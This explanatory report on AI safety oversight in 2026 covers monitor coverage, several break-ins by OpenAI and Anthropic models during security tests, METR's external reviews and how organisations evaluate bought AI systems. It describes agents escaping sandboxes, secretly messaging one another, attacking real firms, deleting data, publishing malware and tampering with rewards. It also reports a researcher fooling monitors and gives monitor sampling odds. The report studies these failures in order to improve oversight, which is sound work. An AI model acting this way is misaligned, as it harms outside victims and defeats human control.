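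ai.rud.is also picks out the coverage of Anthropic's monitors. They checked all of some kinds of internal traffic, but only 0.2% of the kind in which the year's security incidents occurred. If a monitor picks requests at random at that rate, it has a one in 500 chance of checking any given action. For a break-in that took 350 requests, there would be about an even chance that the monitor checked at least one of them, and a single request may look harmless.

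thezvi was sceptical of the risk reports at first but came to value them, because Anthropic revealed alarming things that it did not have to disclose. His favourable view assumes that the company has not left out the worst.

### Grading and retiring public goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap applies the same approach to the company's own plans. Each goal has a target date, and Anthropic (2026) also stated how confident it was of meeting several of the goals. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records the outcomes.

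In February, Anthropic was moderately confident that by January 2027 its own testing would find ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. In October, it said it had met this goal. Across eight questions and three generations of classifier, its automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. The system took a day or two, while the outsiders took weeks or months. Because Anthropic had fixed the comparison months earlier, it could not choose a flattering one afterwards. However, the goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, and the comparison used only the biological classifiers.

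The outcome of one alignment goal was less clear. Anthropic had promised to check a sample of its training data for conflicts with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It ran the check, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. It had also promised to test its alignment arguments thoroughly, but tested them less extensively than it had intended. It retired the goal on 19 October, 18 days after the target date.

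Dropping a check that has found nothing may free up effort for better ones, or it may remove protection against a problem that hasn't happened yet. Anthropic could find out which by deliberately adding some conflicting data and seeing whether the check found it. For now, the roadmap has no dated goal for alignment, although Anthropic had recently concluded that misalignment contributed to several break-ins by its models.

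### The break-ins of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Both companies had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and had relied on the test environment to contain the models.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the incident unfolded. Many of the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they found ways to leave one another messages and to get online. An internal team saw signs of both in late May. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it did not know about the messages. Staff rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had restored contact, and within days they had broken into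 Hugging Face. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover what they had been doing.

OpenAI therefore had a warning roughly six weeks before the break-in, but the warning did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests. The company now promises clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

OpenAI had made other assumptions that proved wrong. It considered training and internal use the riskiest work and concentrated its monitoring there, so the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on these tests. It also gave agents tasks that may have had no solution. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

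Anthropic began searching its own records only after OpenAI's disclosure. It found break-ins by four models, the earliest in January. All occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. According to the instructions, the tests had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic had first disclosed three incidents, though there were more, and a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, pressed it on whether those three were the only ones.

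Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in a later assessment (Anthropic, 2026), after researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now also blames biased reasoning and recklessness, and regrets making strong claims about what its models believed based only on what they wrote.

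A separate test supports the revised explanation. AISI deliberately gave several models internet access and ran one security challenge 122 times. According to ai.rud.is, models acted against real targets in ten of those runs. They took 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Because AISI gave them internet access on purpose, a configuration error cannot explain these actions.

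Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reports that security specialists were less surprised by the escapes than by the companies' inability to detect them as they happened. Staged release may have contributed to this problem, because it treats the time before release as the safe stage and adds safeguards as access widens. These models did their damage in pre-release tests, when the companies were using the fewest safeguards.

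### Slower training and new controls

Both companies slowed reinforcement learning. OpenAI paused it for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and also put its largest planned run on hold. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of this training had resumed by the start of September, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

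In mid-August, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That statement is consistent with the pause, which applied to particular environments and not to the development of whole models. But Anthropic gave its full account of the pause only after most of the training had resumed.

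The companies chose reinforcement learning because they suspect it taught the models to pursue a high score by any means. Fortune (2026) reports that Redwood Research, an outside group that examined OpenAI's incident, also concluded that the agents were seeking scores rather than following a longer-term plan. In April, before the break-ins came to light, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It later discovered that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about other environments.

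Anthropic then tested this suspicion by training a model on 80 real environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's public models went as far. The experiment shows that flawed training can produce such behaviour, but not that it caused these particular break-ins.

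Organisations have also changed how they run tests. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. Anthropic added a classifier that blocks attempts to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to check before every test that the environment is sealed, and to confirm that the task has a solution. It asked them to state limits as instructions ("do not access the internet") instead of claims ("you have no internet access") that may be false.

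Evidence that these changes work is still limited. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but it tuned the monitors using what it learned from that incident, so the result is weak evidence that they would catch a different one. Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such an action only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. Their lower rate could mean that they are more careful or that they are better at recognising tests.

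*We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed another escape in late September and paused training for the second time in three months. The summer's changes had not made its test environments secure, but the company was still willing to stop training.

### Checking the measures themselves

Replacing a failed test or sealing a leaky environment fixes one fault at a time. In the summer of 2026, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argued in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that institutions should also keep checking whether their measures still work. Starting from Goodhart's law, they expect every measure to become less reliable as developers and models adapt to it.

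The first proposal is to use several measures, so that each can reveal problems the others miss. For an automated hiring system, these might include how well it identifies suitable candidates, whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and whether it still works on applicants from other places or periods. If the three were combined into a single score, that score could rise while one of them got worse.

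Anthropic's monitors show why safeguards should not all rely on the same evidence. A monitor that reads models' reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. A second monitor that relied on the written reasoning would have missed it too. The new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour in tests.

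Gasser and colleagues also want a standing body to review whether each metric still measures what its designers intended. Warning signs include scores that suddenly reach the maximum, leading models that all score about the same, gains on a test without gains in real use, and test answers that turn up in training data.

One proposal is to give tests expiry dates, after which a test would be invalid unless somebody showed again that it worked. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep using the test. But replacing tests frequently destroys the record that lets people compare new models with old ones. Testers could reduce this problem by running both the old and new tests on one generation of models.

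Finally, they borrow the idea of double-loop learning from the management theorist Chris Argyris. In single-loop learning, an organisation replaces a failed metric with a better one. In double-loop learning, it also asks why the old metric had seemed good enough. After the break-ins, an organisation using single-loop learning would seal the test environment, while one using double-loop learning would also ask why anyone had thought that testing a model needed less monitoring than training it.

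The claim that every metric decays is probably too strong. A check that the bank's payment software rejects refunds above £50 will not decay, however often an agent encounters it. Scores for a model's behaviour are much more vulnerable. Gasser and colleagues also concede that institutions cannot yet follow their recommendations, though they see a partial precedent in American rules that let makers of AI medical devices plan changes in advance.

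Organisations need good records of how a system performs in use to check whether a test predicts that performance, and such records are scarce. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2026), examined monitoring after release in a March report based on three workshops and a literature review. According to Gasser and colleagues' summary of the findings, testing before release has become increasingly sophisticated, while monitoring afterwards remains underdeveloped and lacks established methods or even common terms. NIST divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Each needs its own methods and expertise, so a company that watches closely for attacks may learn little about how its system affects the people who use it.

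### How much can release teach?

The argument for learning through release is that some failures appear only when real people use a system for their own purposes, and that a small release limits the harm from early failures. More laboratory testing cannot fully replace learning from release. Anthropic makes a similar argument for keeping customers' data. It lets many customers have their data deleted immediately, but says that offering this to everyone would greatly hamper its ability to detect misuse and learn from real use. It has caught several attacks only by looking across many requests over time, and is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, which gives customers somewhat less privacy.

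A small release mostly reveals common failures. Suppose a developer runs a trial of 20,000 tasks. If the system fails on average once in 10,000 tasks, the trial has an 86% chance of showing at least one failure. If it fails once in a million, the chance is only 2%. After full release, at two million tasks a day, the rarer failure would occur about twice a day, so the developer would soon learn of it. Discovering failures after release is tolerable if each one is a mistaken refund, but not if a single one could start an epidemic.

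The cycle of revision also depends on being able to undo a mistake. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Where harm is irreversible, organisations have to learn from simulations and near misses. Nuclear regulators study near misses for the same reason. Monitoring cannot detect some harms, such as misuse on a platform with no logging or a gradual loss of skill among people who rely on the system.

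Even when monitoring works, the lessons can arrive too late. When Anthropic published its August report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of AISI's test. By the time it published its own assessment of the break-ins, it already had two newer models to examine, and METR's investigation was due to last at least eight weeks. The findings, like those of slow laboratory trials, describe models that newer ones have already overtaken. Lessons about procedure stay useful for longer. For example, a rule that nobody may switch off a filter's logging is just as useful for the next model.

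## Who checks a developer's own judgement of risk?

A developer that writes its own risk report also chooses the evidence, weighs it and decides whether it justifies releasing a model. Its staff know the systems better than anyone else, but they tend to share the same assumptions, and their employer earns money from releases. Other industries deal with this by bringing in auditors. Financial auditors compare a company's books with published standards, so two competent auditors should reach much the same result, but no such standard exists for AI safety.

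An outside reviewer can still help by looking for errors in the developer's reasoning. They may also have evidence that the developer lacks or did not use, such as their own tests of the model. They can state their own conclusion, which may differ from the developer's or rest on different grounds.

### Verification, compliance and investigation

People use the word "audit" for several kinds of work. At the bank whose AI agent pays refunds, a reviewer verifies a claim by testing whether the payment software rejects refunds above £50, and audits compliance by checking whether the bank held the unannounced drill it had promised. Neither check would reveal how a fraudster might attack the agent. That open question requires an investigation, in which the reviewer thinks of possible attacks and gathers evidence about each.

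An outsider could verify how many transcripts a frontier AI developer searched, or whether it published its risk report on time. Whether a model has hidden aims and how far AI has sped up a company's research are open questions. METR, the nonprofit that has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, avoids the word "auditor". *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says METR did not mean to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

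### The reviews of October 2025 and March 2026

Anthropic's pilot sabotage report came with an outside assessment, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, a draft critique by its own stress-testing team and sample data from its alignment tests. METR also drew up an assurance checklist of the assumptions its assessment would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm them. It followed up in writing and in interviews, asking, among other things, how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

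METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 was very low. Its main disagreement concerned Anthropic's argument that the model could not reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a simple misaligned thought might not need to be written down, so the model could act on something like instinct and leave no trace for a monitor to read. METR considered this unlikely in Opus 4, and its confidence that the risk was very low fell only slightly. Anthropic had also treated the model's weakness to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, as a sign of limited ability, but METR thought it was barely evidence of this.

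An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published review lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime. Readers got a better report, but they could not see how many issues its first version had.

METR also judged Anthropic's redactions. It asked how much the company had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether they outweighed the public's interest in knowing, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small and reasonable. The only ones that mattered to its assessment concerned the effective compute used to train Opus 4 and how that model differed from Opus 4.1.

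In March 2026, METR reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted text. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it doubted the alignment assessment. The model might have recognised the tests, and the assessment had missed some minor misaligned behaviour that METR knew of, so it could have missed more. METR published separate reviews of two drafts and recommended its review of the earlier one, which shows what it thought of the argument it first received. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the later draft.

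METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence is available only after release, so it cannot inform the decision to release a model. It is also weak if nobody has searched for incidents. For example, one of Anthropic's models carried out a break-in during a security test in January, and Anthropic did not discover it until the summer.

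### The May 2026 review and the staff survey

Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how staff used the model. METR accepted the conclusion in its May review but found the evidence inadequate.

One of its objections was the sample size. Suppose ten employees answer and all say the model cannot do a researcher's job. Even if they are a random sample and answer without error, up to 26% of all staff could disagree with them, at the usual 95% confidence level.

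METR also criticised how Anthropic had framed the questions and how few gradations the answers allowed. If the only question is whether a model can replace a researcher, someone who now works twice as fast with the model will answer no, and the survey will miss the speed-up. METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. People may sincerely misjudge how much a tool helps them.

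Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative. In a survey of ten people, this would turn nine noes and a blank into ten noes. The upper confidence limit on the share of yes answers would fall only slightly, from 28% to 26%. But the missing answer could have been a yes, and when a company wants to rule something out, even one informed employee who thinks it has happened matters. This was the easiest error to verify, because METR only had to compare the answers with the summary.

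METR's broadest objection was to Anthropic's focus on full automation. METR pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the danger, long before it replaced the researchers.

METR accepted the conclusion about automated R&D in Anthropic's risk report, but it would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the work in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. The version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* updated for changes that Anthropic planned to make still finds the report's support for the conclusion inadequate.

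A flawed argument is worth objecting to even when its conclusion is right, because the developer will probably use the same method on its next model, for which the conclusion may be wrong. METR therefore recommended a larger survey with more finely graded answers, and other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

### Four companies in one assessment

A review of one company's report on one model does not cover models that developers use internally before anyone outside knows they exist, or show whether several companies have the same weakness. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into a public overview of the industry.

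METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, concerns the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI act against their developers' wishes. The four companies took part in a pilot covering 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR tested internal models, read the models' written reasoning and examined non-public evidence about the companies' controls. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR sorted its findings into what harm the agents could do, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity.

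The main finding was that AI models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments", according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. In a rogue deployment, agents operate without permission to pursue their own aims, such as getting more computing power. "Minimal" is an important qualifier because starting a small unauthorised operation is far easier than keeping a large one going while staff try to shut it down.

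The METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misaligned model. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that he disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but that they had no access to his notes and brainstorming and would have caught him almost immediately if they had. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same, because monitors can read their written reasoning.

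That comfort depends on whether the monitors are running and the models write down what they intend. Two months after METR published the report, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests in which the monitors that read the agents' reasoning were not running. The agents seem to have been pursuing test scores rather than longer-term aims, so the incident only partly confirms METR's warning. It does support METR's decision to examine internal use, because a review of released products would have missed it.

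### Low risk and a crossed threshold

In October 2026, METR did a lighter review of the misalignment argument in Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments, mostly to wording, but did not change their conclusions. Anthropic used neither its veto nor its right to redact.

Meanwhile, METR was carrying out a much deeper study of how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, METR saw internal training metrics and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received the unreleased models themselves, so it relied on Anthropic's measurements of them.

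The study found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI was much of the reason, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The estimate is rough, and the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

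METR drew on the same access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The two judgements are compatible because the threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which can happen while the models doing the research are still unable or unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Crossing the threshold matters even when the present risk is low, because faster research leaves less time to prepare for the next model.

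In its public report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

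METR was right about this. Suppose the plausible values are centred on 1.97 and spread about as widely as METR's range of 1.3 to 3. If they follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure exceeds two is about 47%. Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high, which would lower that chance somewhat. Even so, a reader of the public version would have assumed that the company was comfortably below the threshold, when it may already have crossed it.

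METR published this nearly four months after the date of the models in question. That same week, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it.

### Who decides what the public sees

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

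The redactions cover points that a sceptic would particularly want to examine. Cotra notes that they include METR's reasons for thinking that automation accounts for most of the present speed. Mowshowitz adds that they include the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears on whether the acceleration will continue. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the assessment at all.

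METR's eleven weeks of access therefore gave the public a better-informed opinion but little new evidence. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Another reviewer with the same access might have reached a different conclusion, and without the evidence, outsiders cannot judge which would be right.

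The terms of external checks have varied widely. For example, METR (2026) carried out a short test of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release under an unpaid agreement.

| METR's work in 2026 | What it could use | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Internal models with visible reasoning, and non-public evidence | Decide which non-public evidence METR could publish |
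| Test of Mythos 5.1, September | The model for ten working days, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | Review and edit METR's summary |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part |
| Research acceleration, November | The private risk report, internal data and interviews | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had done so |

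A developer's right to edit a review deserves as much suspicion as a right to redact it, because an edit can soften a sentence without readers knowing. Readers can at least learn of a redaction if the reviewer is allowed to disclose it. METR did, however, approve the final text on Mythos 5.1.

In October, Anthropic announced more generous terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff received access like that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, whose access and rights to publish are more limited.

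OpenAI has given access to more organisations. In October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research finished three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

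Having four assessors makes OpenAI less exposed to any one group's blind spots. But an agreed scope gives the company a say in which questions the assessors ask, and a person with an employee's access is more likely to come across a problem that nobody thought to include. Requests for delay could also matter a great deal when a new model arrives every few months. Anthropic's terms for METR are stronger on paper, but much depends on what "narrow" means. The November redactions are not encouraging, although that study began before Anthropic announced the new terms.

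### The case for public evidence

The researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the discussion of verifying and auditing starts in the wrong place. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and no company makes claims that cover all the important questions. Lasting safety will probably need technical standards that apply to every developer, and nobody can write those without knowing what companies do now and how well it works. Cotra therefore thinks outsiders should first help to produce evidence, by forming hypotheses about the risk and finding ways to test them, and should publish as much of it as they can.

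Cotra expects several benefits. Developers would learn enough about one another's safety methods to try them, which they can seldom do through private channels. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from speed, could help set standards. Everybody could also see whether an evaluator had done a good job. If evaluators publish only their verdicts, a company can choose a friendly evaluator and few people will notice.

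Cotra works for METR, although she writes in a personal capacity, and she led the Frontier Risk Report with her colleague Hjalmar Wijk. She is therefore recommending more of the work her employer does. But she also asks for more criticism of METR's methods, and she concedes that METR has not fully met her standard. Its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in included an appendix on methods but left out the prompts and the code.

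Her argument is strongest where claims are vague, but not all claims are. The miscounted survey answer was easy to verify, and the claim that acceleration had not reached a factor of two was specific enough for METR to dispute. Verification and investigation can also support each other, since METR found the problem with that claim during a wider inquiry.

A harder problem is that Cotra wants competitors to learn from published evidence, while Anthropic redacts evidence to prevent them from doing so. The conflict is mild for many safety methods. A developer that explains how its monitors work gives away little, although attackers might use some of the information. But rivals may be able to use evidence about why research has sped up to speed up their own, so publishing it more widely could increase the danger it was meant to reveal. Companies could publish the size of an effect without the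 technique behind it, though METR found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing the secret.

### Independence and money

Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Chan and Huamani report that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. It does accept access to models and free use of them from the companies it assesses, which it uses for its engineering and research as well as for evaluations.

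METR's dependence on companies for access is probably a bigger worry than the money. It cannot examine unreleased models or internal data without a company's permission, and a company that dislikes a review could be less willing to grant access next time. That risk can affect what a reviewer writes even if nobody makes a threat.

A reviewer's agreement is stronger evidence that a risk report is sound when the reviewer rejects more of the unsound ones. Suppose that 80% of risk reports reach a sound conclusion, and that a reviewer agrees with 95% of those. If the reviewer also agrees with 60% of the unsound reports, their agreement raises the chance that a report is sound from 80% to only 86%. If they agree with just 20% of the unsound reports, it raises the chance to 95%.

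METR accepted Anthropic's overall rating of the risk in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026. It also criticised the company publicly, saying in May that the company's evidence was inadequate and in November that Anthropic might have crossed a threshold it had reported not crossing. Accepting the rating four times might suggest that METR is too easily satisfied, but a reviewer anxious to please would not have made these criticisms. METR has not yet had to tell a developer that the risk from a model is unacceptable.

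Outside access also creates a security risk, because thieves can target any reviewer who holds a developer's secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should subpoena METR's full report and whatever else Anthropic knows about the acceleration. Legislators would not depend on the company's goodwill for further access, but they would need technical help to interpret the evidence, quite possibly from the same small group of specialists.

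## How do organisations manage AI systems that they did not build?

METR can examine a developer's internal data because the developer gives it access. Most organisations that use AI, such as hospitals, banks, schools and public agencies, buy a system through a supplier and cannot inspect the model's training, weights or internal monitoring. But they control what staff use the system for, which records and tools it can reach, who checks its output, and how work continues if somebody switches it off.

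### Why a developer's results do not transfer

Suppose a hospital wants software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the developer's test, the software flagged 90% of patients with sepsis and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. Half of the 1,000 test patients had sepsis, so it raised 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones. In the hospital, only 2% of patients have sepsis. Among 1,000 hospital patients, the same software flags 18 of the 20 with sepsis and 98 of the 980 without it. Only about 16% of its alarms are now correct, compared with 90% in the test, and nurses may start to ignore them.

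Error rates can also be worse than the developer reported. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used American sepsis model on records from the University of Michigan's hospital. Epic, the developer, had reported that the model would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time. Wong's team found 63%. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

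Schwartz and colleagues explain that someone has to study people using a system to learn whether it improves their work. More scores from the developer would therefore not have helped the hospital.

### Two frameworks and what they leave out

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) groups AI management under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital that followed it would name someone responsible for the sepsis software, describe which wards use it and whom a missed case would harm, count missed cases and false alarms, and act on the results. NIST intends the voluntary framework for organisations of every size and sector. A 2024 supplement covers generative AI, which produces text, images or code. NIST is now revising the main framework, partly because the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

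ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements that an outside auditor can certify an organisation as meeting. To meet them, an organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls and justify any it omits, audit itself, and correct any problems it finds.

Neither the NIST AI Risk Management Framework nor ISO/IEC 42001 includes a test for AI systems or a limit on how often they may fail. NIST leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance. ISO certification covers how an organisation manages AI, so a hospital could be certified while using a sepsis model that misses two-thirds of cases. The management process is still useful because it should make someone responsible for counting the missed cases.

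### Contracts

A deployer can count failures only if its contract allows it to. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent American law school that nearly signed a licence forbidding any "test or review" of an AI product. The restriction was removed after last-minute negotiations. Ho and colleagues suggest that the restriction may have been standard wording, or that the school may have had more bargaining power than it expected.

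White House rules from 2025 require American federal agencies to test high-impact AI in realistic conditions before using it, write an impact assessment, have an independent reviewer in the agency look for gaps in the assessment, and monitor the system once it is in use. The agencies' contracts must allow them to do this.

A private buyer can ask for the same right to test, as well as access to logs, prompt notice of security incidents, limits on how the supplier uses the buyer's data, and a workable way to end the contract. Advance notice of changes to the model is especially valuable because a supplier can replace a model overnight, leaving the buyer with test results for the old one.

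### Pilots and comparisons

Many pilots teach an organisation very little. Ho and colleagues cite a leading law firm whose lawyers tried a custom-built assistant for more than a year, apparently without rigorous measures of the benefits. Pilots that rely on volunteers are also weak evidence, because keen users may do well with any tool. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) points out that an instructor's choices about AI depend on the instructor, the institution and the course, which makes it hard to generalise from one classroom to another.

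In a better pilot, the organisation chooses at random which of two similar groups gets the system, then compares their results. The other group should continue current practice, since that is the real alternative. A tool that makes mistakes in 4% of cases is an improvement if staff make them in 6%, provided its mistakes are no more serious. The organisation can first run the system in the background, where its output affects nobody, then give it to a few staff and finally to everyone.

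### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials from 2026 show how much the effect of an AI tutor can vary. All three report it in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' results are spread.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the most encouraging result, from a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Half the classrooms, chosen at random, used Google's Gemini tutor in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned each lesson, had students work in pairs with the tutor, and then led a discussion. Scores in these classrooms rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th.

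Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote and scored the tests without knowing which students had used it. The trial did not follow students long enough to see whether the gain lasted. The 95% interval was wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Stronger students gained most, and if that trend is linear, a student who started one standard deviation below average would gain only about 0.06.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found smaller gains in a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The trial randomly assigned whole grades to use Khan Academy's practice software, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, in daily sessions for students who were behind in mathematics. Assignment to the programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Earlier studies had found similar gains from the same software without AI. That comparison is weaker evidence than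 the trial's result, because no group in the trial used the software without the tutor.

Nearly all students in the trial tried the tutor, Khanmigo, but the median student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The trial therefore cannot show what the tutor would do for students who used it seriously. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, emphasises a higher estimate of 0.14 for a full year of active participation. A school deciding whether to buy the programme should start from the lower figures, because its own students will also join and leave during the year.

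Access to an AI tutor appears to have harmed students at a large American public university. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity on the course website by 0.90. Across all courses, the estimated reduction in grades was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Grades are also a less uniform measure than a common test, and students may have moved some of their activity from the website to the tutor.

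These trials differed in country, age group, product and outcome, so they cannot show which difference mattered. The teacher's role is one plausible explanation. In Sierra Leone, teachers built lessons around the tutor, while in Tennessee students had to choose to ask it for help. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that learning improved among 7,200 students when instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes, which gives this explanation some support. But none of the three tutor trials compared the same tutor with and without a teacher's direction. A head teacher who had read only the Sierra Leone study could not have been confident that a tutor would help in another school.

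The products also changed during the trials. Google replaced the model behind its tutor after six weeks, and in January 2026 Khan Academy set Khanmigo to open by default. By the time a school reads the results, the product on sale may differ from the one tested.

### When a person checks the output

Deployers often rely on staff to catch an AI system's mistakes. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists, all qualified to read mammograms without help. The radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from AI. The most experienced classified 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

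Reviewers also need time. A clerk who has to approve 600 letters in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each. An organisation can test its reviewers by adding letters with known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### How banks manage uncertain models

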